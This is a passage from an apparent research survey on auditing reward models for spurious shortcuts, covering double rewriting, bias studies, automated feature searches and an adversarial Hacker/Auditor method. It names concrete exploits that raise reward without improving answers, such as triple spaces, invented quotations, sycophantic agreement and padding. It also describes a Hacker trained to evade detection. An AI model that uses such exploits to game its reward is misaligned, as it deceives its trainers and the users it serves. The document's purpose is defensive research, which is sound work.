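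A pattern that predicts the labels may be legitimate. In film reviews, words such as "brilliant" and "worst" predicted the label with average odds ratios of about 5, as expected when the task is to recognise praise and blame. Apologies in the Safety subset may be legitimate too, because many of its prompts call for a refusal and people who refuse often apologise. The phrase "step by step" in mathematics is more likely to be a shortcut, because including it does not make a solution correct.

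### Rewriting the answer

To test whether a reward model uses a feature, an auditor can have a language model rewrite a response to add or remove only that feature, then compare the scores of the resulting counterfactual pair. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer produces different rewrites from asking for one that is more helpful because it adds relevant information, and so measures a different feature. They recommend reading a sample of the results and revising the instruction until the rewrites change the intended feature.

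Reading a sample of rewrites is a good way to check that the intended feature changed, but a worse way to notice other changes. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If the original answers contain typos and the rewrites do not, the difference in reward includes the effect of the corrections.

Revel and colleagues faced this problem when they added a small rewriting test to their regression. A 7-billion-parameter model changed the tone of 1% of the pairs while trying to keep the meaning. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked the same way as people fell from 74% to 71%. To address the problem, they labelled the rewritten texts again, kept only those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed, and estimated the effect of each feature that had changed. Only a change in positive sentiment had a significant effect. When a preferred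 answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%. This analysis, too, covers only changes in the features that were labelled.

#### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, corrects for unintended changes without a list of them. The auditor rewrites an answer to remove the feature, then rewrites the result to put the feature back, and compares the two rewrites with each other. The original drops out of the comparison. For an answer $y$ that has the feature, the estimated effect is

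$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the feature and $\text{Re}(\cdot,1)$ is a rewrite with it. For an answer that lacks the feature, the auditor adds it first and then removes it.

One example tests whether beginning with a vowel affects the reward, which it should not. The original text is a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typing errors. It scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant but also fixes the errors, and the result scores −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The second rewrite begins with a vowel again but has no errors, and it also scores −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is 0, which is the correct effect.

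The cancellation follows from two assumptions. Write $W$ for the feature, $Z$ for everything the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything it may change by accident. Suppose first that the reward is a sum of two parts,

$$R = g(W, Z) + h(\xi),$$

with the prompt left out for brevity. A single rewrite then gives

$$\big[g(1,Z) - g(0,Z)\big] + \big[h(\xi) - h(\xi_1)\big],$$

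where $\xi$ belongs to the original and $\xi_1$ to the rewrite. The first bracket is the effect the auditor wants. The second is an error, and it remains on average if the rewriter tends to improve the text. With two rewrites, the error becomes $h(\xi_2) - h(\xi_1)$. Suppose also that the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change whether it is adding the feature or removing it. Then $h(\xi_1)$ and $h(\xi_2)$ have the same average, and the error disappears over many answers.

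Reber and colleagues tested this in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the first case, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, varying the number of misspelled words. The true effect of the vowel should be about zero regardless of the number of typos. As typos increased, both the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite showed a growing penalty for beginning with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

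In the second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a review is favourable. Length should have little effect on this classifier. They selected reviews so that the correlation between length and favourability grew steadily stronger. The effect of length estimated by the simple comparison closely followed this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

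For several leading reward models of the time, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and a smaller effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of the simple comparison. One of these models was designed to correct an earlier model's biases, including its bias towards length. By the double-rewrite estimate, it improved less on length than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

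#### Where rewriting goes wrong

Reber and colleagues prove that their method works under certain assumptions, but they don't claim that those assumptions always hold. They may not hold for length, because a rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer, often an explanation or an example, and cut something to shorten it. These side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel, and the estimate combines the effect of length with the effect of whatever the rewriter tends to add.

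The assumption that the reward is a sum of two parts fails if accidental changes affect the reward more in some answers than in others. For example, a reward model might penalise a typing error heavily in a formal report but hardly at all in a joke. If the feature under test is formality, the penalty for an error then depends on that feature, and the effects of the errors may not cancel.

An auditor can look for such failures by selecting samples that differ in how strongly the feature correlates with another feature, as Reber and colleagues did with length and praise. If the estimate changes from sample to sample, the errors are not cancelling. A stable estimate is encouraging, but only for the correlations the auditor varied.

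Removing several features at once can also overstate the effect of each one. Ravuru and Srivastava studied classifiers of toxic comments and often removed all the suspicious patterns in a comment together. These edits lowered BERT's toxicity scores for comments with interjections by about 24 percentage points. When they removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A combined edit attributes the effects of the other removed features to each feature, as a regression can, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what any one feature contributes.

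Rewriting is also inexpensive. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Collecting human judgements to compare with the results costs much more.

### Comparing reward models with readers

Bharadwaj and colleagues combined double rewriting with human judgements. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. For length, structure and jargon, they used questions that people had asked chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions in which the user expresses an opinion. For vagueness, they used research questions, mostly written by people, for which a vague answer would clearly be a fault. GPT-4o wrote the answers. Each answer was rewritten twice, first to exaggerate the feature and then to tone it down.

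They scored the pairs with four reward models built on Gemma or Llama and trained on the same Skywork preference data. The first measure, the skew, is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version. It averaged over 60%, with 89.5% for list structure and 60.1% for length. The second measure, which they call the miscalibration rate, is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of three human readers. It averaged 39.4%.

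Random choices would conflict with readers' choices about half the time, so a conflict rate of 39.4% is only modestly better than guessing. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, and lowest for list structure, at around 15%.

Sycophancy shows why the second measure is necessary. The reward models preferred the sycophantic version about as often as readers did, so the skew alone would suggest close agreement, but the models disagreed with readers in 40.6% of the pairs. This can happen if, for example, a model and its readers each favour the sycophantic version in half of the pairs, but not the same half.

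Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much more of the feature one version of each pair had, using the number of tokens for length and the presence of a list for structure. They then correlated this difference with the choice, which gave the average correlations reported earlier, −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Squaring these correlations shows that the features account for about 13% of the variation in the reward model's choices and about 1% in people's. Both shares are small, but the correlations have opposite signs.

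With 100 pairs, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two features could easily be due to chance. Readers could also declare a tie, but the miscalibration formula counts anything short of a majority for the exaggerated version as a choice against it. A reward model that slightly preferred that version would therefore be counted as disagreeing with readers who saw no difference. All the questions were single messages in English.

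### Five biases in five reward models

That study used readers' tastes as the standard. Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers, so they could count how often a bias made a reward model choose a wrong answer over a right one. They tested three models from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and the older DeBERTa-based model from OpenAssistant. The Skywork models share a training method but are built on different language models. The table shows some of the results in per cent, except for the hedging column, which is in percentage points.

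| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers wordy correct solution | Accuracy lost to hedging | Agrees with wrong user | Agrees with right user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63 | 60 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43 | 84 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58 | 100 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 24 | 96 |
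| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 31 | 89 |

#### Length

The length test used the school mathematics problems, with right and wrong solutions of similar length and a longer rewrite of each right one. The DeBERTa-based model scored concise right solutions above wrong ones about as often as chance, but it scored wordy right solutions above wrong ones 83.7% of the time, so nearly all of its apparent accuracy came from length. The four newer models were less accurate when the right solution was wordy. The accuracy of AllenAI's model fell 25 points, to slightly better than chance.

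These figures come from a single rewrite, so they also reflect anything else the rewriter changed. It was told to add explanation, detail and context, and a small model may introduce errors when it triples the length of a solution. Comparing the wordy solution with a condensed version of itself would be a cleaner test. But if the wordy solutions are still correct, scoring a wrong answer higher is a fault in the reward model, whatever the cause.

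#### Hedging

The hedging test added the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When only the correct answer had this phrase, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the unhedged wrong answer over the hedged correct one about 73% of the time.

A penalty for hedging would be more defensible if it were larger when the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On the same mathematics questions, however, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct form of the correct answer every time, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as one set of general-knowledge questions on which AllenAI's model correctly preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct one 62.6% of the time.

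Fein and colleagues also added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and recorded which level each reward model scored highest. They measured how closely this level correlated with whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. The highest rank correlation was 0.35, for Skywork-Llama-8B, while the DeBERTa-based model's was almost exactly 0.

#### Answer position

LLM judges that see two answers side by side may favour one because it comes first or second. Most reward models score one answer at a time, so they cannot have this bias. Fein and colleagues tested a different effect of position. They moved the correct option in multiple-choice prompts through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied.

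On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 percentage points for the DeBERTa-based model and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the others. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was only 0.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so an auditor who tested only MMLU would have missed most of these position effects. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics still differed by 24.3 points between first and last place when the options appeared in an ordinary sentence. The DeBERTa-based model favoured options that came last, and the others tended to favour the first over the last.

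#### Model style

The fourth test concerns whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For a language model $m$, let $s_m(y \mid x)$ be the log-probability it assigns to an answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Any common phrase gets a high value from every model, so Fein and colleagues subtract the median value from a panel of other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

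A high value means that the text is unusually typical of model $m$. Fein and colleagues computed this value for ten language models on 4,800 answers and correlated it with the rewards. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for the five reward models, although some language models reached 0.2 to 0.4. They squared these correlations to estimate that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and with 4–16% for the most affected language models.

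This test shows only a correlation. The other four tests change the prompt or the answer directly, so they give better evidence that the reward model itself is at fault.

#### Agreement with the user

The last test added a suggested answer to the user's message, on questions that the reward model got right without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured agreement 24% to 63% of the time. For comparison, the right-hand column of the table shows how often they favoured agreement when the suggestion was right. AllenAI's model agreed with right suggestions almost every time and with wrong ones 58% of the time, a clear case of excessive deference. The DeBERTa-based model agreed with wrong suggestions slightly more often (63%) than with right ones (60%). Since it had ranked all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, the 60% rate suggests that almost any addition to the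 prompt disturbs its scores. Its 63% rate may therefore be due more to this instability than to deference.

RewardBench 2 scores predict these biases poorly. Skywork-Llama-8B has the highest score of the five models, but it also has the second-largest hedging penalty and agrees with wrong users more often than Skywork-Qwen-8B does. The ranking would be little help to a developer choosing a reward model to train an assistant that should admit uncertainty.

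### Significance and effect size

Fein and colleagues report statistically significant biases in every model they tested, but significance alone does not show how much a bias matters. Suppose an auditor has $n$ counterfactual pairs, and the difference in reward within a pair has mean $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s$. The usual test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\bar{d}}{s}\,\sqrt{n}.$$

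The ratio $\bar{d}/s$ is a standardised effect size, often called Cohen's d. Unlike the test statistic, it does not grow with the number of pairs. With an effect size of 0.1, 100 pairs give $t = 1$, which chance could easily produce, and 10,000 pairs give $t = 10$. The bias is equally small in both cases, but the auditor can be more certain of it with 10,000 pairs.

Standardised effect sizes also make reward models comparable, which is why Reber and colleagues report them. One model's rewards may run from −8 to 6 and another's from −1 to 1, so a half-point increase is small for the first and large for the second.

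A small sample can hide a real effect. This may have happened in Ravuru and Srivastava's sentence task, where the pattern with the highest odds ratio was a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. Removing this pattern lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by about 7 percentage points on average, but only 27 examples were available. The effect size was about 0.32, and the result was not significant ($t = 1.6$). Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that a test of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect that large. They think it more likely that the models do not use the pattern, but the data do not rule out that the models do.

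Under their rule, a model relies on a pattern only if the average shift in predicted probability is in the expected direction, larger than 3 percentage points, and significant at the 1% level. This prevents a tiny or statistically uncertain effect from being counted as reliance.

Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 19 harmless features at the 5% level should expect about one of them to look significant by luck. Revel and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Ravuru and Srivastava instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the patterns they report, which is less strict and suits a search through hundreds of candidates. They also require each pattern to pass the test again on data that wasn't used to find it.

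Reward Auditor is a framework that audits reward models with hypothesis tests. It compares a model's confidence in the better answer before and after a controlled change to the inputs. It then reports how sure the auditor can be that the change weakens the model's preferences (statistical significance) and by how much (effect size).

A drop in confidence can reveal a weakness even when accuracy doesn't change. In the two-feature example, the model scores the correct, longer answer above the wrong one by a gap of 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88. If the auditor pads the wrong answer to the same length, the gap shrinks by nine-tenths, to 0.2, and confidence falls to 0.55. Accuracy stays at 100% because the model still chooses the correct answer in every pair.

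## Searching for shortcuts nobody has listed

An auditor has to suspect a shortcut before testing a reward model for it. For example, Skywork-V2-8B gives many answers a higher score when three spaces separate the words instead of one. An auditor working from the lists that Bharadwaj, Fein, Revel and their colleagues used would have missed this, because none of those lists includes the spacing between words.

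Checklists also go out of date, because people compile them from faults they noticed in earlier models. An auditor who looked only for a preference for long answers would miss the length penalty in several newer reward models. Auditors searching for unlisted shortcuts have to generate their own candidates, which can come from preference data, scored answers, the reward model's activations, or a policy trained to earn high scores.

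Preference data are the easiest place to look, since searching them requires no reward model. In the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic search found that apologetic refusals predicted the label "chosen" with an odds ratio of 161, and every answer containing one had that label. In the Ties subset, which the benchmark's designers built to keep the labels neutral, length still predicted the label with an odds ratio of 2. Nobody had told the program to look for either pattern. But a search of the data can't reveal a fault that the reward model inherited from its underlying language model.

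### Proposing features from scored answers

Wang and colleagues search the reward model's own behaviour. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as requests for the assistant's opinion on political figures, and generated prompts for each. Six open-weight language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. For each topic, the search then runs in rounds:

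1. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes specific features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before showing them, so the language model believes it is explaining why some answers did badly. This steers it towards features that people would dislike. After merging near-duplicates, they start with 64 features.
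2. A language model rewrites answers to add each feature, and the average change in reward gives $R(A)$. The search drops up to 40% of the features, starting with those that add the least reward.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, compares the two versions for each remaining feature, which gives the win rate $J(A)$. The search drops up to 30% of these features, starting with those that the judge likes most. The judge accounts for most of the cost, so it sees only features that passed the previous step.
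4. The search keeps the 16 features with the best combinations of high reward and low win rate.
5. A language model reads each of these features with its history and proposes four variations. Old and new features go back to step 2.

Step 4 selects features using a Pareto frontier, the set of features that no other feature beats on both measures. Suppose feature A adds 2 points of reward and has a win rate of 0.4, B adds 1 point with a win rate of 0.1, and C adds 0.8 points with a win rate of 0.3. B beats C on both measures because it adds more reward and has a lower win rate, but neither A nor B beats the other on both, so A and B form the frontier. The search takes the frontier, removes it, finds the frontier of what remains, and continues until it has enough features. This keeps both features that add a lot of reward and have a win rate slightly below half with the judge, and features that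 add less reward but have a much lower win rate.

Five rounds test 320 features per topic, the original 64 and 64 variations in each later round. Wang and colleagues compared this with a three-round search and a single round, each also testing 320 features. To compare the results, they sorted the surviving features by reward and computed

$$\text{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\Big),$$

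where $e_i$ is a numerical representation of the feature's description and the inner product measures how similar two descriptions are. A feature that adds 1 point of reward but has a similarity of 0.9 to a stronger one contributes only 0.1. This stops a search from scoring well by finding one bias and rewording it many times. The five-round search did best and the single round worst. Wang and colleagues could afford only one run of each, and only six topics produced features to compare, so they treat the ranking as tentative.

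#### Confirming the candidates

With 320 features per topic, some will look like biases by luck or because of a rewriter's habits. Wang and colleagues therefore test the final candidates on separate prompts with three rewriters: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. For each rewriter, a one-sided t-test gives a p-value, the probability of an effect at least this large if the feature had none. They put the three p-values in increasing order and combine them as

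$$p = 2\,p_{(2)},$$

where $p_{(2)}$ is the middle value. The result is small only if at least two rewriters show the effect. They then apply a Bonferroni correction and require a corrected value below 0.01. Their description of the method bases the correction on the candidates within a topic, but the published p-values fit a stricter one, multiplication by all 17 candidates. With p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4, for example, the combined value is 0.0004 and the corrected value 0.0068, so the feature passes although one rewriter showed nothing. The judge's preferences go through the same procedure.

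To save money, Wang and colleagues compare each original answer with a single rewrite. Without the second rewrite that Reber and colleagues use, a rewriter's accidental changes do not cancel out. To guard against them, Wang and colleagues rely on strict instructions to leave even mistakes and harmful content alone, and on agreement between rewriters. GPT-5 mini gave at least 95% of each rewriter's pairs a score of 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature. These scores are reassuring, although GPT-5 mini was one of the three rewriters and so graded some of its own work.

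### Ten biases in one reward model

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B). The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of those candidates passed both tests. The table shows the range of results across the three rewriters.

| Topic | Feature added to the answer | Reward added | Judge win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official, with no source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
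| The model's consciousness | Technical clarifications in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to "continuously learn" | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
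| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

One of the seven rejected candidates shows why it helps to test with more than one rewriter. On requests for TikTok ideas, one rewriter's version of "long, multi-sentence bullets" added 6.37 points, more than any result in the table. The other two rewriters' versions added 0.27 and 0.99, so the first rewriter probably changed something else as well. An audit that used only that rewriter would have reported a very large bias.

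Another candidate, ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!", failed for a different reason. It added about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but its win rate was exactly 0.5. The two-part definition therefore misses it, even though it is a real case of the polite stock phrase shortcut.

The evidence is weaker for two of the confirmed biases, which passed both the reward test and the judge test with only one rewriter. They still count as confirmed because a feature can pass each test with a different pair of rewriters. For encouragement to gather evidence, one rewriter's versions passed both tests, gaining 1.73 points of reward with a win rate of 0.32. Another rewriter's versions gained 2.08 points, but the judge slightly preferred them. The third rewriter's versions had a win rate of only 0.11 but gained no reward. The results for "common mistakes that get people caught" follow the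 same pattern. The other eight biases passed both tests with at least two rewriters.

Many of the published examples start from a one-line refusal. For instance, one edit adds advice to talk to a mental health professional after "I can't help with that." Any extra sentence changes such a short answer a great deal, so the reward model may be rewarding any added sentence rather than the advice itself. Adding an irrelevant or neutral sentence of the same length would help to separate these explanations.

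#### From a typo to triple spaces

The spacing bias began with an accident. One of the sampled answers to the political prompts contained a typo, and the language model proposed typographical errors as a feature. The search then went through four descriptions:

| Round of variation | Feature | Reward added | Judge win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
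| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual from word to word | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word instead of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two features lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. They stayed in the search because each filter removes only a limited share of the features and the judge strongly disfavored both. A search that kept only features with a positive effect would have dropped them before finding triple spaces. None of the sampled answers that Wang and colleagues checked contained triple spaces, so the language model could not have found the feature by reading them. It found the feature by varying a similar one.

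Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 prompts in each. The effect ranged from +2.37 points on conspiracy theories to −3.68 on drafting workplace emails. It was mostly positive for conversational prompts and negative for code, mathematics and web pages. The average across topics was about 0.07, so an auditor who tested an even mixture of them would probably have concluded that the reward model ignored triple spaces.

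#### Invented details

A search may also find a narrow case of a broader bias. On questions about plausible events that never happened, one search found that unsourced quotations raised the reward. In one example, the original answer declines to discuss a newspaper's publication history, and the rewrite adds a denial from an invented editor-in-chief, Jane Doe.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favoured invented details in general, so before seeing the test results they wrote a broader description by hand, asking for specific and subtly false information about the event. Adding such information raised the reward by 2.52 points, about twice as much as adding quotations did, and had a judge win rate of 0.156. A person had to read the candidate and generalise it to find this broader shortcut. Penalising only fabricated quotations would have left most of the problem in place.

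### Scoring every one-token answer

Wang and colleagues' search depends on what a language model proposes. Exhaustive token search, which Christian and colleagues used to compare Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, avoids this by scoring every token in the vocabulary. It requires only the reward model's scores, but a great many of them. Christian and colleagues have released their code and the reward models they trained.

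An earlier application of this search to ten open reward models found that models developed for similar purposes could rank the same tokens very differently. The rankings also changed with the wording of the prompt, and the models overvalued common words. Some models gave troubling scores to words for particular identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful answers. The search covers every word that is a single token, so an auditor could have found these scores without first suspecting a problem with any particular group.

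For a given prompt, this search covers every one-token answer, so if it finds no shortcut among them, there is none. Doing the same for two-token answers is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 10 billion of them. One-token answers also have no lists, explanations or spaces between words, so the method can't detect most of the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found. One-word answers are rare in reward models' training data, so a strange score may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than a preference that affects ordinary answers.

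### Decomposing the reward model's activations

With access to the weights, an auditor can look for candidates inside the reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates an activation $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $f_i(h)$ is how strongly the feature is active. To measure a feature's effect on a text, the auditor subtracts $f_i(h)\,d_i$ from the activation and lets the reward model finish its calculation. If the reward falls, the feature had been raising it.

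Researchers tried this on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained autoencoders on six of its layers, each with about 32,000 features. Removing every feature in turn would have been too slow, so they used gradients to estimate each feature's effect, shortlisted 300, and removed those one at a time. They then read the texts in which a feature mattered most, guessed what it represented, and wrote new prompts to test the guess.

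Several of the features were superficial. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did telling the user that they were right. Web addresses lowered the score, and an answer with a made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. It still scored lower after the features that responded to web addresses were removed, so those features explained only part of the penalty. The reward model was also weak by current standards, and there is little reason to expect the same faults in a newer one.

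The search covered only the roughly 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, out of more than 150,000, so it could have missed features that matter elsewhere. An autoencoder may also split one concept into several features or fail to represent it. The auditor still has to decide what each feature means and whether it deserves reward. Wang and colleagues report that their first attempts to find undesirable features this way were less fruitful than their language-model search, but they still consider the approach viable.

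Autoencoders may be more useful alongside rewriting. If a rewriter shortens an answer and also drops its final full stop, an auditor reading both versions may not notice the missing full stop. Comparing the active features in the two versions could reveal this accidental change, if the autoencoder has a feature for it.

### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to name the features behind a reward model's choices. The explainer receives a prompt and two answers, with the higher-scoring one marked, and describes behaviours that might account for the difference. It first learns by imitating explanations from GPT-4o, which sound plausible, though many are wrong about the reward model.

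He and colleagues then test the explainer's own explanations in two directions. If the explanation is "restates the user's situation", a rewriter adds a restatement to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes the restatement from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples, and an equal number that fail at least one become the rejected examples. They then train the explainer on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model.

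He and colleagues evaluated explainers for three reward models on 300 new pairs each, with three explanations per pair. After the second stage of training, 38–48% of the explainers' explanations passed the tests in both directions, compared with 35–38% of GPT-4o's. Yet a language model given the explainers' explanations predicted which answer had the higher reward 82–92% of the time. An explanation can be enough to predict the winner even if it describes something that only accompanies the rewarded feature.

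From 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues extracted six candidate biases:

- padding an answer with redundant explanation
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's context
- broadening the answer beyond the question
- sounding decisive
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty

In one example, the rewriter adds an unsupported "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a prediction. Open-ended descriptions help because a checklist item such as "confidence" would combine the last two candidates, although one adds certainty and the other qualifies it.

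The method needs scores for new answers but no access to the reward model's internals. Its candidates come only from existing differences between the paired answers, so triple spaces would not be among them unless one of the answers contained them. Language models also decided which features were unrelated to quality, but repeating a user's constraints, for instance, may be useful when it confirms that the answer has taken them into account. Unlike Wang and colleagues, He and colleagues did not measure a win rate for each feature. An auditor should treat the six features as suspected shortcuts and compare them with human judgements.

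### Training an adversary

An optimiser can search for high-scoring bad answers without describing any feature. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write high-scoring answers. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker maximises

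$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(h_{x,y})\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $A(h_{x,y})$ is the Auditor's estimate for an answer with activation $h_{x,y}$. The Hacker $H$ loses reward when the Auditor detects it, so it has to find less obvious exploits, and the Auditor then trains on those. The last term is the same penalty as in ordinary RLHF.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues select examples by comparing them with a human-labelled pair for the same prompt, using the score

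$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how far the reward for the Hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the preferred answer, relative to the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ is the cosine similarity between the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, both measured in the activations. A high $S$ means the Hacker gained a lot of reward by moving in a direction that the labellers' choice doesn't support.

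The two-feature example shows a weakness of this score. The preferred and rejected answers differ by (1, 3) in correctness and length. Suppose the Hacker writes a wrong answer that is longer than the rejected one by 10. Its reward is 6 points above the rejected answer's, while the preferred answer's is 2 points above, so $G = (6 − 2)/2 = 2$. But its direction, (0, 10), is close to (1, 3), with a cosine of about 0.95, so $S$ is only about 0.1. If the same reward had come from a feature unrelated to correctness or length, $S$ would be 2. The score is therefore least sensitive to shortcuts that the preference pairs support, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures aligned with the preference direction may need other methods. In their experiments, selecting examples by $G$ alone worked nearly as well, so the method does not depend entirely on $C$.

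Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The rewards barely separated the two groups, averaging 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average probability that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's activations evidently contain information about exploits that its score doesn't reflect.

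The experiments covered three known faults, sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on programming tests, so they do not establish that the method can find an unlisted one, though there is some evidence that it might. Training a Hacker only to cheat on programming tests also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detection transferred less evenly. Beigi and colleagues measured the probability that the Auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, for which guessing gives 0.5. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length scored 0.75–0.77 on the other, but transfer to or from programming gave only 0.55–0.62.

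This method requires more access than the others described here, including the reward model's activations, preference pairs and enough computing power for reinforcement learning. It also doesn't explain the examples it produces, so a person or another language model still has to work out what the high-scoring answers have in common. Because the Hacker starts from an ordinary language model and is penalized for moving away from it, it may never produce something as unusual as triple spaces.

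### What an empty search is worth

If a search finds no shortcuts, the reward model may be sound or the search may have missed them. How much the auditor should conclude depends on the search's recall, the probability that it finds a shortcut when there is one. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial probability that the model has a shortcut and $q$ the recall. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that a shortcut remains after an empty search is

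$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1 - pq}.$$

If $p$ is 80%, an empty search lowers the probability to 29% when recall is 90%, but only to 78% when recall is 10%.

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough check of recall for one bias. Triple spaces raised the reward by more than the margin of error in 11 of the 20 topics, but the search reported them in only one. It missed them on conspiracy theories and on questions about the model's consciousness, where the effect was larger than on political opinions. In five of the 11 topics, the search produced no candidates of any kind, even though this bias was present. The follow-up measured only the reward, not the judge's preference, but the judge seems very unlikely to approve of triple spaces in those topics.

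An auditor can test a search more deliberately by planting biases, because the auditor then knows what the search should find. Wang and colleagues planted three biases, each favoring one feature: opening with a word such as "Certainly", using section headers, or using lists. They used the same reward model in two roles, as the model being audited and as the judge. When an answer had the planted feature, they added a fixed amount to its score in the first role and subtracted the same amount in the second. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate the effects of the answer's other features, then checked whether the language model proposed the planted one.

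It often did so even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the features the language model proposes do not separate high scores from low ones. It may also have been guessing from general knowledge, since opening phrases, headers and lists are well-known biases. If so, the test overstates how well the search would find an unfamiliar bias.

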